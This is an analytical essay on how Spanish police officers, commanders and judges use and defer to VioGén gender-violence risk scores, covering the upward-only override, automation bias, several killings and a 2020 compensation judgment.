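# Human oversight of police risk scores: how officers, commanders and judges use them, and when they defer

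## How a police risk score is made and who can change it

Many police forces use a standard set of questions to estimate how likely a victim is to suffer further violence. In some forces, the answers only help an officer form a view. In others, a formula turns them into a risk score, a number or a level such as low, medium or high that shows how likely further harm is. The force then uses the score for triage, sorting cases by urgency to decide who gets officers' time and protection first. Every formula of this kind gets some cases wrong, and the usual safeguard is to let a person replace the level with another one, which is called an override.

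Spain's VioGén system scores and tracks cases of violence against women by partners and former partners. Catanzaro (2020), in *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, calls it by far the most complex programme of its kind in the world. The Spanish Interior Ministry started it in July 2007, and the two national police forces and hundreds of local ones work with it. Catalonia and the Basque Country have separate police forces, and the Basque police score cases with their own 20-question scale, the EPV-R. The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025), an order to the police, sets the current rules for VioGén. It took effect on 30 June 2025 along with a rebuilt platform, VioGén 2. By the time the ministry signed the order, officers had made more than 7.1 million assessments for more than 831,500 women.

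### From the interview to the level

On 24 February 2018 a psychologist in Castellón, whom Catanzaro names as Itziar P., went to a police station to report threats from her husband, some of which she had recorded on her phone. An officer asked her questions, entered her answers into VioGén and issued a report that rated the risk as low. Seven months later her husband killed their two daughters and himself.

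A woman who brings the same report to a station today first meets the officer who opens the investigation and makes the first assessment, using a form called the VPR (*Valoración Policial del Riesgo*, police risk assessment). The Ministerio del Interior bars the woman and everyone else involved in the case from filling it in. The officer first checks her account, where possible, against the man's account, witnesses, relatives, documents and what colleagues saw at the scene. The officer then marks each item yes, no or not known, and must finish before the woman leaves the station.

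*Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres* (García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez, 2023) lists items on the history of violence, the man's characteristics, the woman's vulnerability, any children, and aggravating circumstances. The number of items has changed between versions; VPR4.0, used in Castellón in 2018, had 39. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez also note that the ministry's 2019 guide told officers not to ask the questions as if they were administering a questionnaire. So the officer listens to the woman's account and marks the form based on it. At this step the officer sees far more than the form has room for, and is the only person who can correct a mark. The woman can add to her account, but she does not enter anything on the form.

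Victims can leave out a good deal when they talk to police, and a formula can't weigh what they leave out. Catanzaro reports a case recalled by the president of the judiciary's observatory on domestic violence. A woman told police that her husband had stolen her car keys, but she was too frightened to say anything else. He killed her the next day.

The ministry has not published the formula. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén from its early stages, told Catanzaro that it is a simple algorithm which gives more weight to the items that studies have tied most closely to repeat violence. The simplest formula that fits this description is a weighted sum. Let x₁ be 1 if the officer marks the first item as present and 0 if not, and let w₁ be that item's weight, and so on for all n items. Then

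S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and fixed cut-off points on S divide low from medium, medium from high, and high from extreme. That is a reconstruction. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez stress that outsiders know neither the weights nor how the items interact, and in 2023 they could not tell whether VioGén used machine learning. The Ministerio del Interior has since answered that last point: the system does not learn from its results, and its cut-off points do not move as it runs. If the formula really is a plain sum, an item marked "not known" would add nothing to it, and a thin interview would pull the level down. The ministry does press officers to keep such answers to a minimum, though it gives data quality as the reason.

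Since March 2019 the system has run two calculations. One estimates the risk of any new assault, and the other, the H-scale, estimates the risk of a lethal one. López Ossorio told Catanzaro that he and his group based the H-scale on a four-year study of the factors behind killings. A high-risk result on the H-scale raises the case's risk level and can mark the case as one "of special relevance", both without the officer's input.

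### Upwards only

Once the level appears on the screen, the officer can only raise it. Under rule 3.8 of the 2025 instruction, officers may raise the level (*al alza*, upwards) if they judge that the woman's protection requires it, based on signs that the form's indicators do not capture. Rule 6.2 gives them the same power at later reassessments, and neither rule provides for lowering the level.

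The one-sided override is older than VioGén 2. Officers had the same power to raise and no power to lower under the instruction of 2016 and under that of 2019, which replaced it on 13 March 2019, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 5/2021, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2021). García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez describe the rule as it stood in 2023 and add that officers seldom use it, so that in their view VioGén works in practice as a fully automated system. (The figure that usually backs this up is an acceptance rate of 95%, meaning the share of assessments in which the officer leaves the level alone.)

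The one-sided override probably survives the reform, so officers can still raise a risk level but not lower it. Some passages of the Ministerio del Interior's new text do seem to allow more. The definitions let officers modify the result when they have information that warrants it, without specifying a direction, and a later paragraph has the officer adopt the final decision "in agreement or disagreement" with the system. But the same sentence ties the officer to the rules of the protocol, and the rules on changing a level cover only raising it. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) presents VioGén 2 as a reform that widens the room for human oversight and gives officers back a fuller judgement. The instruction does call for more sources and better interviews, but its rules on the override do not clearly give officers more room.

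Officers can raise a level on their professional judgement, but they can lower it only by changing an answer on the form. They may fill in the VPR as often as they need to until the police report goes to the court, within 72 hours at most, and only the last version counts. An officer who learns that a reported weapon never existed can change that answer and run the formula again. But an officer who expected "low" could also mark the doubtful items so that the level comes out low, and the file would then show a score that the officer accepted.

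The officer who made the assessment also validates the level. The ministry's scoring rules do not require a supervisor to countersign. A superior becomes involved when the measures that go with a level exceed what the officers on the case can decide or deliver. The officers must then inform whoever controls the staff and equipment, and record the problem in the system. This is a check on resources that high levels trigger, so it gives a commander no occasion to look at a case that officers have scored too low.

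### What follows from the level

Each level carries police measures that officers must apply at once, and higher levels include the measures of the lower ones. Sánchez López (2019), in *La diligencia policial de valoración del riesgo de violencia de género*, notes that the risk report has led to police protection that does not depend on a court order. The table lists the measures and deadlines from the 2025 instruction and the case counts from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

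| Level | Active cases, 31 October 2025 | Main police measures | Next reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,006 | Information, emergency numbers, advice on self-protection, contact by phone or in person as means allow | Within 60 days if court measures are in force, 90 if not |
| Medium | 14,753 | Personal interview, occasional random patrols at home, work and the children's schools, escort to court where there is a risk | Within 30 days |
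| High | 988 | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, request to the prosecutor for an electronic tracking device | Within 7 days |
| Extreme | 23 | Permanent protection in person, intensive control of the man's movements | Within 72 hours |

Of the 104,770 active cases, 85% are rated low risk. The step from low to medium matters most in practice, because patrols and a mandatory personal interview begin at medium.

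Reassessments use a second form, the VPER (*Valoración Policial de la Evolución del Riesgo*, police assessment of how the risk evolves). In medium, high and extreme cases, officers complete the first VPER after the court's first decision on protection and no later than fifteen days after the VPR. In cases of special relevance at medium or high risk, they have to wait at least seven days, because the ministry wants to prevent a sudden drop in the level during the critical period. Specialised officers carry out the first VPER, so a second reviewer sees the case at this stage. They see the file, any information that other institutions have entered, and a notice if the system ever marked the case as one of special relevance. They can raise the new level by hand. After a new complaint or a breach of a court order, officers use the VPR again.

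The woman also learns most about her score at this point. Officers must tell her the level and the main indicators behind it. She cannot change either, but the police must reassess if she gives them new information.

The system generates a report of the VPR result, which the officer attaches to the police file for the prosecutor and the judge. The report lists every indicator with its mark and gives the resulting level. In some cases the system adds an automatic notice, for instance one that flags the case as potentially lethal and recommends a forensic evaluation. Judges cannot alter the level, because only police can enter or delete data in VioGén, as García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez explain. They can ask the police for a new VPER. They can also depart from the score when they rule on a protection order, which has its own legal test. Even if the level stays at low, an order keeps the case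 active and brings the deadline for the next reassessment forward from 90 days to 60. The *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), by the ministry's Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, describes the assessment as intended to help the professional decide and as in no case proof of the reported facts.

Judges can see that the officer marked "jealousy" yes and "weapons" no, but they are not given the weights, so they cannot tell how much either answer changed the result. Sanz Gallardo regards this as a constitutional problem, since a judge who cannot reconstruct an assessment cannot really question it. That seems right about the formula but too strong about the case as a whole, because the judge also has the woman's statement and the rest of the police file.

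### Four levels, and a revision under way

Before 2025 the scale had a fifth level below low, *no apreciado* (no risk observed). The Ministerio del Interior said it dropped this level because the name did not fit some cases in which assaults, which could be serious, later took place. It then divided the low level into cases with court measures in force and cases without.

The practical effect on the women concerned is less clear, because their follow-up looks much the same. Under the old rules, a woman rated *no apreciado* received the same police measures as any other complainant and a review of her level every three months, according to the Equality Ministry (Ministerio de Igualdad). A woman now rated low risk without court measures receives the information and assistance any citizen would get, some police contact as resources allow, and a reassessment within ninety days. The new label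 no longer implies that there is nothing to worry about, which may well affect how she, the officer and the judge read it.

In January 2026 two officials in charge of VioGén, Belén Crego and López Ossorio, announced a larger change, a thorough revision of the indicators and forms, in El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). They expected to add digital violence, attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy and threats to kill the children, and to remove items that no longer predict anything. López Ossorio called strangulation the main indicator of lethal violence in cases with physical violence. Until strangulation has its own item, an officer who hears of it may have to use the override to raise the risk level and give it due weight.

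The recalibration fell to Crímina, a crime research centre at the Miguel Hernández University in Elche, whose team is also studying whether artificial intelligence could improve the algorithm. Its director, Fernando Miró, said in El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* that the State Secretariat for Security, the part of the ministry that runs VioGén, had always given the team a red line, that an algorithm cannot decide alone. The team planned to finish before the summer of 2026, and the State Secretariat would then decide how to put the changes into practice. Miró is a contractor, but his account matches the ministry's position in the 2025 instruction, where police staff take the decisions. The limit is easy to meet on paper, because it is met even if an officer confirms every risk level within a second.

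### Why errors at the low end stay hidden

Triage is meant to give high-scoring cases more attention, and with more than 100,000 active cases nobody has proposed a serious alternative. But attention is also how officers find out that a score was wrong, and lower-scored cases get less of it. Over ninety days, a case that stays at extreme risk comes up for reassessment about thirty times, one at high risk about thirteen times, one at medium risk three times, and one at low risk without court measures once.

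Other rules also limit the attention that low-scored cases get. Only cases at medium or above can be marked as having special relevance, so a low score never brings the judge an automatic recommendation to look further on that ground. After the first report, the police send the judge and the prosecutor a VPER result only if the level has gone up. The police may also end active follow-up of a low case if no court measures are in force, the assessor sees no objective conditions for a new assault, and officers have spoken to the woman at least once and reassessed her after the court's decision. As a safeguard, the Ministerio del Interior now requires a supervised period of at least three months before closing cases that were at medium or above in the past three months, carried a special mark in the past year, or drew at least two further complaints in their first six months. A case that was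 scored low from the start, and whose victim did not complain again, meets none of these conditions.

A false negative, a case scored low in which serious harm follows, usually comes to light through the harm itself. Errors at the extreme level are harder to identify. If a woman at that level suffers no new assault, the score may have been too high, or the guard outside her door may have prevented one. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez conclude that nobody can ever count the system's correct predictions exactly. Scoring a case too high takes up officers' time and restricts the man's liberty, while scoring it too low may lead to a death. The one-sided override is a sensible response to that difference, but it depends on someone reviewing the low cases, for which the rules require the fewest reviews.

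### Agreement, deference and automation bias

When an officer leaves a level at low, the file shows little about why. The officer may have weighed the woman's account, reached an assessment from training and experience, and found that the score matched it. There is nothing wrong with such agreement. But the officer may instead have deferred, adopting the score in place of his or her own assessment. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) defines deference as treating another agent's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from that agent. An unchanged "high" is even harder to interpret because the override rule does not let officers lower it. The officer may have agreed, deferred, or thought the level exaggerated but been unable to change it.

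Deference can be reasonable, according to Jovchevski and colleagues, where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that they cannot check, or could not check in a reasonable time. VioGén fits this description poorly. Catanzaro cites a 2017 study in which López Ossorio's team put its area under the curve between 0.658 and 0.8. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a new assault scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The system is therefore useful for sorting cases, but leaves plenty of room for error in any single one. It may still sort them better than unaided officers would, but the figure doesn't measure that. An officer can also check a good deal by playing a recording or phoning a neighbour.

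Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue without checking the contrary evidence at hand, or despite knowing that evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first form weak and the second strong. In a case like the one in Castellón, an officer showing the weak form would see "low" on the screen and complete the assessment without playing the recordings the woman has offered. An officer showing the strong form would play the recordings, hear the man say that they will all end up dead, and believe that the woman is in danger, but leave the level at low on the assumption that the computer must know better. Both examples are hypothetical; Catanzaro does not report what the Castellón officer did with the recordings. Jovchevski and colleagues treat the weak form as close to negligence and use the word "deference" only for the strong form.

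Jovchevski and colleagues use an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues to answer the objection that the strong form may not exist, because people who drop their own view may never have been confident in it and were sensible to drop it. In the experiment, 28 pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without advice from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they gave up their own assessment for the system's. This improved the result 29 times and spoiled a correct assessment 38 times, or in about 7% of all assisted estimates. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that low confidence does not excuse this, because trust is well placed only if it matches how good the system actually is. The results count against the claim that such deference is always rational. They are weaker evidence that any particular pathologist was biased, since someone who follows advice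 of unknown quality will sometimes do worse as a result, and the experiment did not control for confidence.

Some deference has little to do with bias. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count it as bias when an operator's workload makes checking unreasonable, and they treat separately professionals who follow a tool because departing from it could hurt their careers. Both probably occur in police stations. Sanz Gallardo attributes the influence of VioGén's risk levels partly to anchoring, where the first value a person sees becomes the reference for later judgments, but also to workload and to each level coming with its measures already attached. Telling an overloaded officer to think more critically would not help much.

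Selective adherence means following the tool when it confirms what one already thinks and discounting it when it does not. An officer might doubt one complainant, believe another, and get a "low" score for both. He accepts the first score as proof that he was right and raises the second. His override rate looks healthy, and in the second case he may have done what the rule is for. But the woman he doubted has had no independent check, because the score happened to agree with his prejudice.

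## Cases in which a judge had the score on file

A woman can request a protection order when she reports violence to the Spanish police, who must send the request to a judge immediately. The judge receives the police file, including the risk score, and hears both the woman and the man she accuses in person. Officers can only raise the risk level, but the judge can treat the risk as higher or lower than the score indicates. The hearing should therefore be a good chance to correct a wrong score before it does harm.

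### The test for a protection order

A protection order restrains an alleged aggressor, for example by forbidding him to contact the woman. Article 544 ter of Spain's criminal procedure law requires reasonable indications of an offence and "an objective situation of risk" for the victim. The woman or the prosecutor can request the order, or the judge can act without a request. Before deciding, the judge holds an urgent hearing with the woman, the prosecutor and the alleged aggressor, who may bring a lawyer.

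The score bears on the second condition. Under article 282 of the same law, the police assess the victim's circumstances to choose provisional police measures, but the court makes the final decision. No rule binds the judge to the police's view of the risk. The Audiencia Nacional, a national court that hears compensation claims against ministries, confirmed this in a judgment of 30 September 2020 (appeal 2187/2019). It described the score as specialised advice that helps the judge assess the objective risk, alongside other means of assessment, but does not decide the question. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021), written by a judge in the criminal chamber of the Supreme Court, reproduces much of the judgment.

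A forensic assessment is one of those other means. Under 2011 guidelines that Magro Servet reprints, forensic doctors assess the risk only when a court asks them to, and in urgent cases they do so in under 72 hours. The guidelines warn of a margin of error and forbid doctors to express the risk as a percentage.

María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga's gender violence court, says in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* (2025) that VioGén is far from the only element she uses to assess danger. She sometimes grants orders to women whom the system rates at negligible or low risk, and sometimes finds no danger in a case rated medium or high. Her account is good evidence that judges know they may depart from the score. It is much weaker evidence of how often they do, because she is one judge describing her own practice, and she spoke to the journalist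 after social media users had attacked a colleague for refusing an order.

Judges have good reasons to look at the answers behind a risk level. On the Basque police's EPV-R scale, some of those answers are opinions. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* explains that officers decide whether someone is very jealous or not very jealous, and whether the person comes from a country with "a different culture to the western one". A judge who has heard both people can disagree with such an answer without knowing anything about the formula.

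### Stefany González Escarramán, 2016

Stefany González Escarramán was 26 and lived near Seville. In September 2016 she told the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two national police forces, that her husband had punched her in the face, choked her and thrown things at her, including a kitchen ladle that hit their three-year-old child. After an interview of about five hours, VioGén rated her risk as *no apreciado*, the lowest of the five levels then in use. She went to court the next day with a swollen black eye. The judge refused the order, citing the score and the husband's lack of a criminal history. About a month later he stabbed her to death in front of their children. The New York Times reported her case in a 2024 investigation of VioGén that The Star republished.

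The judge may have deferred to the score, but the reasons in a ruling are not a reliable guide to how a judge reached it. She had two opposed accounts, because the husband claimed that he was the one under attack. If she already doubted the wife's account, she could have used the score because it supported a refusal, which would be selective adherence, and the ruling would read the same as if she had deferred.

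The refusal also affected police follow-up. Under the 2016 rules, as Magro Servet's extracts describe them, the police had no deadline for reassessing a woman at the lowest risk level unless a court order was in force, and they could mark her case inactive. An order would therefore have kept the case open and set a date for the police to reassess it. The refusal, which the score had helped to justify, prevented a scheduled review that might have corrected the score.

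### Lina Guillén, 2025

Lina Guillén, a 48-year-old mother of four, lived in Benalmádena, near Málaga. In January 2025 she reported her estranged husband for threats. VioGén rated her risk as medium, the third of five levels. A judge in Málaga refused her request for a restraining order. On 9 February she died at home, where police put out a fire and found possible signs that someone had beaten and strangled her. Her husband faces charges over the attack.

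International coverage tends to present the score as the cause of the refusal. In *Spain Uses an Algorithm to Rank Women's Safety, but It Sometimes Fails*, a report for Australia's ABC News, Diss and Wilson (2025) write that the woman got a medium score and that the courts refused the order "as a result". The Olive Press (2025), an English-language newspaper in Spain, also links the refusal to the rating, but adds that the court cited contradictions in her statement and a lack of evidence of an objective threat.

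The Spanish reports rely on one source, the Tribunal Superior de Justicia de Andalucía, the region's high court, which gave the press two reasons for the judge's refusal to grant Lina protection. According to Diario de Sevilla's *El juez denegó la protección para Lina* (2025), the judge found that the case did not meet the conditions in the criminal procedure law. The high court also said that the refusal was based on the VioGén assessment, which had put the risk at medium "since the circumstances of the case were not high-risk". laSexta's *La mujer asesinada en Benalmádena pidió una orden de alejamiento* carries the same account through the news agency Efe, and HuffPost's *La mujer asesinada en Benalmádena (Málaga) pidió una orden de alejamiento* also repeats it. The court's account supports the claim that the score played a part in the refusal, but it does not establish that the score alone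 decided the case.

The court classified what Guillén had reported as threats, coercion and a minor offence of degrading treatment, and sent the case to a fast-track trial. It therefore seems to have accepted that there were indications of an offence, so it probably refused because it found the second condition, objective risk, unmet. The score is relevant to that condition. But the government's representative in Málaga, Javier Salas, spoke of "some possible contradiction" in her account, and doubts about it could weaken the case for either condition. The high court's sources said she had told the court that her husband raised his hand but never hit her, whereas The Olive Press reports that she claimed he had hit her in the past.

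A medium level is an odd reason for refusing protection. Only about 15% of active cases are at medium or above, and about 1% are at high or extreme. Levels tend to fall as a case ages, so the shares are probably larger among new complaints. A judge who refuses an order because the level is medium rather than high applies a standard that very few women would meet. Article 544 ter requires an objective situation of risk but doesn't say the risk must be high. On this reading, the judge relied on the score but misunderstood what the level meant.

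It is also possible that the judge disagreed with the police. A medium rating is a police estimate that the woman needs patrols and regular contact. If the judge weighed the evidence and found no objective risk, she rated the risk lower than the police did, as Gutiérrez says she sometimes does, and the score can hardly be blamed for the refusal. The high court's wording fits the first reading better, because it gives the medium rating as a ground for the refusal. However, La Razón's *La Fiscalía también solicitó una orden de alejamiento para el presunto asesino* reports that the prosecutor, who also had a duty to look at the case, had supported Guillén's request despite the medium rating.

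It is less clear what the police did after the refusal. Guillén died about 20 days after her complaint. A high rating would have required weekly reviews, so at least two before her death, while the 30-day deadline at medium did not guarantee any. But laSexta and HuffPost both report that her case was inactive and that she had no protection measures. That seems inconsistent with a medium rating, and neither outlet explains it. If the reports are right, the rating was not the only problem, because she was not getting what a medium rating was supposed to bring.

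### Lobna Hemid, 2022

A judge granted Lobna Hemid a restraining order despite her low risk score. On 11 January 2022, in a flat outside Madrid, her husband smashed a wooden shoe rack and beat her with one of the pieces. Neighbours heard her scream. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her, and VioGén rated the risk as low. The police released him the next day, and Hemid obtained the order a few days later.

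According to the Star, which relies here on family and friends, her husband largely ignored the order, moved into a flat less than 500 metres from hers and kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law, Jesús Melguizo, asked her public lawyer for help and says he was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Seven weeks after the first report, when she was 32, her husband stabbed her to death and killed himself.

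Melguizo's recollection of the lawyer's remark is second-hand evidence about the police. It does not establish that an officer ever turned down a request because of the score, or even that anyone reported the threats. If someone did report them, the low score was no excuse for doing nothing. Molina Sánchez (2026) explains in *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa* that the rules at the time treated a breach of a restraining order as a new incident, which required a new assessment on a separate form. A report of the threats should therefore have led the police to reopen the score.

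If nobody reported the threats, the remark itself may have done harm. A lawyer who believes the police will not act on a low score has little reason to call them, and a family that hears this from a lawyer has even less. The police then receive no new information, so the risk level does not change.

The original assessment may also have rested on little information. The police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to finish the interview and go home. Her neighbours told the New York Times that officers had not interviewed them. Administrators at her children's school, who had seen signs of trouble, said the same. The police have not released the form, so outsiders cannot tell which answers produced the low level. The judge found sufficient grounds to grant an order within days. A judge can disregard the score at the hearing, but the level stays in VioGén and still determines how much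 police attention the woman gets afterwards, including how closely police check that the man obeys the order.

### The judgment of 30 September 2020

González Escarramán's parents and two children claimed compensation from the State. They argued that the Guardia Civil's rating of *no apreciado* had directly caused the judge's refusal and was the decisive factor in her death.

Spanish law entitles people to compensation for harm caused by the operation of public services, unless the cause is force majeure or they have a legal duty to bear the harm. The claimant has to prove that the service caused the harm. The statute does not require fault, although Molina Sánchez notes that many scholars object to this and that courts have sometimes required fault under other names.

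The Audiencia Nacional identified three linked acts behind the death: the husband killed her, the judge denied the protection order, and the officers failed to recognise the risk. It could examine only the third. The family had not claimed against the judge's refusal, and Spanish law allows compensation for a wrong judicial decision only after a separate procedure, under article 293 of the law on the judiciary, has established a judicial error. Nobody had appealed the refusal either, so it was final. The court therefore judged the officers' conduct without ruling on whether the judge, who had the clearest power to correct the score, should have recognised that it was wrong.

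Before the case reached the court, the Council of State, the government's senior advisory body, had recommended rejecting the claim. Its majority reasoned that the Guardia Civil's assessment was only a preparatory step for the judge's decision, so it could not have caused the death. The majority suggested that the family's proper route might be a claim for judicial error. The Audiencia Nacional adopted much of one long dissenting opinion from the Council.

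The dissent began with the evidence already in the file. A medical report recorded abrasions on the woman's neck and chest, a bruise under her left eye and a swollen cheekbone, which matched her account of being punched and grabbed. The husband had no injuries, although he said she had attacked him. She had made an earlier complaint about threats with a knife and later withdrawn it. She had also said that he forced her to have sex, which by itself should have raised the seriousness of the case. The judge's ruling has "(sic)" after that statement, which the dissent found indefensible whoever had added it.

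There were also leads that the officers had not pursued. The husband's mother had witnessed the assault and tried to separate the couple. The violence had gone on for six months, so neighbours might have known about it. The husband had been a police officer in the Dominican Republic, and his wife said that he had once wanted to kill his first wife with his service weapon. A 1981 treaty allowed the Spanish authorities to ask for his criminal record there. The wife had no close relatives in Spain and very little money of her own, and she was afraid that he would take the children.

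The missing record matters for the judge's ruling too. She had given two reasons for refusing, the score and the husband's lack of a criminal history. These may not have been independent, because the police are supposed to investigate the aggressor's history before they assess the risk. If no one had asked the Dominican authorities, "no criminal history" meant only that Spanish officers had not found one, and the same gap may have lowered the score.

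Some of the strongest evidence came after the hearing. González Escarramán was seeing staff at a municipal equality office in Olivares, who recorded her account of an attempt to kill her with a blade. On 22 September, five days after her complaint, her husband walked in on an interview there. The staff wrote that she went pale, trembled, wet herself and could barely speak. The Guardia Civil were in touch with the office as late as 10 October, six days before her death, but did nothing to change the rating. The judge could not have used this evidence in September, but it bears on the officers' duty to keep following the case and their power to raise the rating.

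The dissent is less convincing on two points. It first claims that the killing by itself proves the rating wrong, but a killing can follow even a careful assessment that reasonably rated the risk low. It then concludes that a proper inquiry would have produced a rating of "high" or "extreme". That may be right, but readers can't check it because the formula is unpublished. The ministry could have filled in the form again with the missing facts and reported the result. Neither objection undermines the finding of poor police work, which depends on what the officers could have learned at the time.

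The dissent also found no completed forms in the file. But the Audiencia Nacional accepted that the officers had followed the protocol by making the assessment, applying the measures and informing the woman. It faulted the estimate itself. It held that protecting women from violence requires more than collecting data for an automated form, and needs specialised officers who keep reassessing the risk. The Interior Ministry had to pay compensation because the court found that the officers had missed a risk, and that recognising it could have allowed them to foresee or prevent the murder.

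The parents had asked for €70,000 each, and for €117,196 and €118,543 for the two boys. The court awarded €20,000 to each parent and €70,000 to each boy, a total of €180,000, which was a little under half the claim. It rejected the economic part of the losses because the parents lived in Santo Domingo and the household had depended on the father's income. In setting the sum, it also considered other causes of the death, naming the killer's act and the judge's refusal to grant protection, although it had declined to review that refusal.

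### How a score that binds no judge can cause harm

The State's lawyer argued that the police assessment does not bind the judge, and the court agreed. That raises the question of how a wrong score could have affected the outcome, since the judge saw the woman in person, with a black eye, and the law required her to reach her own view.

The score can matter whatever the judge decides, because in practice the level binds the police with or without a court order. In Hemid's case, the judge granted an order and the low level still stood. At *no apreciado*, the level brought only advice and telephone numbers. The court reasoned that if the officers had recognised the risk, they would at least have applied police protection that might have prevented the killing. That reasoning doesn't depend on whether the judge was free to ignore the score.

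Magro Servet instead sees the key to the judgment in the Guardia Civil's failure to give the judge adequate information about the real risk. This goes further than the court needed to, but it is reasonable. A house buyer is not bound by a surveyor's report, but may still have a claim if the surveyor missed a crack in the wall. Advice can cause harm when the adviser knows that someone will rely on it, and the police attach the VioGén report to the file so that judges can use it. The argument needs evidence that the judge's decision depended on the advice. In González Escarramán's case the judge cited the score, which is some evidence, though she might have refused anyway. In Guillén's case the evidence is weaker, because a more careful reading of the same medium score could have supported an order.

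Chief Inspector Isabel Espejo, who heads the National Police's family and women's unit in Málaga, told the BBC that VioGén does fail, but that the only guilty party in Guillén's death was the person who killed her. That is hard to dispute as a statement about criminal guilt, but compensation law applies a different test. Under the case law that the Audiencia Nacional applied, a third party's act frees the State from liability only if it is strong enough to break the link between the public service and the harm, and the court looked at whether the authorities could have foreseen the harm and taken precautions. Police protection exists to deal with the danger from a violent husband, so it would be strange if his violence always excused a failure to protect.

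The judgment is weakest where it moves from what could have happened to what would have happened. The court accepted that even stronger protection cannot always prevent a murder, but it still found a causal link because recognising the risk *could* have prevented this one. Almost any extra measure could have prevented it, so this test alone would make the State liable for very small failures. In one passage the court also said that the State must answer for such harm even where the service has worked normally. Taken literally, that would require compensation after every killing of a woman who had asked for protection, and would make the pages on the officers' omissions unnecessary. It is therefore better to read the judgment as resting on those omissions.

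Molina Sánchez proposes to deal with the uncertainty directly, through a doctrine known as loss of opportunity. Under a strict rule of proof, a family that cannot show that proper protection would have saved the woman gets nothing. Under her approach, the State pays for the chance of survival that it took away, provided that the chance was real and significant. In the simplest version, let D be the full value of the harm and q the probability that a proper response would have prevented it. The State then owes

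C = q × D

so that a harm valued at €300,000, with a 40% chance of prevention, leads to €120,000. She wants to estimate q from statistical studies of VioGén itself, which would replace what she sees as arbitrary sums. (The Audiencia Nacional's award of just under half the claim was not a calculation of this kind.)

However, q is hard to estimate. Women at higher levels receive more protection but were also in more danger to begin with, so comparing them directly with women at lower levels would make protection look less useful than it is. Killings are so rare among registered cases that any estimate for them will be rough. Still, it seems better to use an open estimate that people can dispute than a sum whose basis nobody can reconstruct.

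Molina Sánchez also distinguishes four ways protection can fail. Officers may gather too little information or fill in the form wrongly, the tool's design may underrate a risk, the police may not carry out the measures a risk level requires, or they may fail to reassess after a new incident. The 2020 judgment concerns the first of these and, through the equality office, the last. The court held the State liable because officers had accepted a risk level without doing the work that could have changed it. It did not find that the algorithm was faulty, so a force that wants to avoid another such judgment has more reason to investigate than to adjust the formula.

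### Killings, refusals and everything else

The cases of González Escarramán, Guillén and Hemid became known because all three died. Williamson (2026) reported in *Quesada killing puts VioGén ‘low risk’ rating under scrutiny* that a low-risk rating in Quesada, in the province of Jaén, also came under scrutiny in 2026, after a 38-year-old woman was found dead and the Guardia Civil detained her former partner. When a judge sets aside a low score and grants an order, and the man stays away, there is no killing to report and usually no compensation claim. The same is true when a judge follows a low score that turns out to be right.

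In 2020, Magro Servet put the share of requests that courts granted at 71%, so judges refused nearly three in ten. Three well-documented deaths show that a score can be among a judge's reasons for refusing, and make it plausible that a low risk level continues to limit police attention after a judge has granted an order. They don't show how many of the other refusals were influenced by the score, or how many of those were mistaken. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody knows systematically how VioGén influences the courts or the police, because the studies have not been done. Such a study would need to cover hearings at every risk level, record what the judge decided and why, and follow the women afterwards, including the great majority whose cases are never reported in the press.

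## What official counts show about acceptance of the score

Journalists and researchers often repeat that officers leave VioGén's risk level unchanged in about 95% of cases. This figure does not fill the gap Medina describes when he says that nobody has studied the system's influence systematically. It is old, the people who repeat it do not explain what it covers, and it could result from careful review as easily as from careless review. It is more useful in combination with the ministry's figures on repeat violence, because together they put an upper limit on how many errors officers can have corrected.

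### Where the 95% comes from

Spanish officials gave the figure to the New York Times in 2024, for the investigation that The Star republished. Catanzaro had reported the same percentage four years earlier, attributing it to an unnamed "2014 study". *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, takes the figure from a 2014 thesis by Zurita Bayona at the Autonomous University of Madrid. This is probably the study Catanzaro cited, since the years match.

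Eticas repeats the percentage without saying how many assessments it is based on, which years they come from, or whether they include reassessments. The thesis can't cover anything later than 2014. The ministry's researchers gathered data in late 2015 to validate VPR4.0, the form from the Castellón case, and the H-scale followed in 2019 and VioGén 2 in 2025. So the 95% describes officers who used a much older version of the system. Under the ministry's instructions, officers could raise a risk level but not lower it from 2016 onwards. If they could also lower it before then, some of the other 5% may be reductions.

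Eticas also changes the claim at one point, writing that 95% of *officers* chose not to alter the score. The acceptance rate would be 95% if every officer overrode one level in twenty, but also if one officer in twenty overrode every level and the rest overrode none, which would be a different problem. Eticas first presents the idea that busy officers question the score less as something "some suggest", citing a 2020 article by Estévez Mendoza, but states it as fact in its findings. It gives no number in either place.

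The officials who spoke to the New York Times may have had a new count, since the ministry runs the database, or they may have repeated the figure from 2014. The Star gives no period or total to show which. Finding the same round number after ten years and several revisions suggests repetition, though officers' habits may not have changed.

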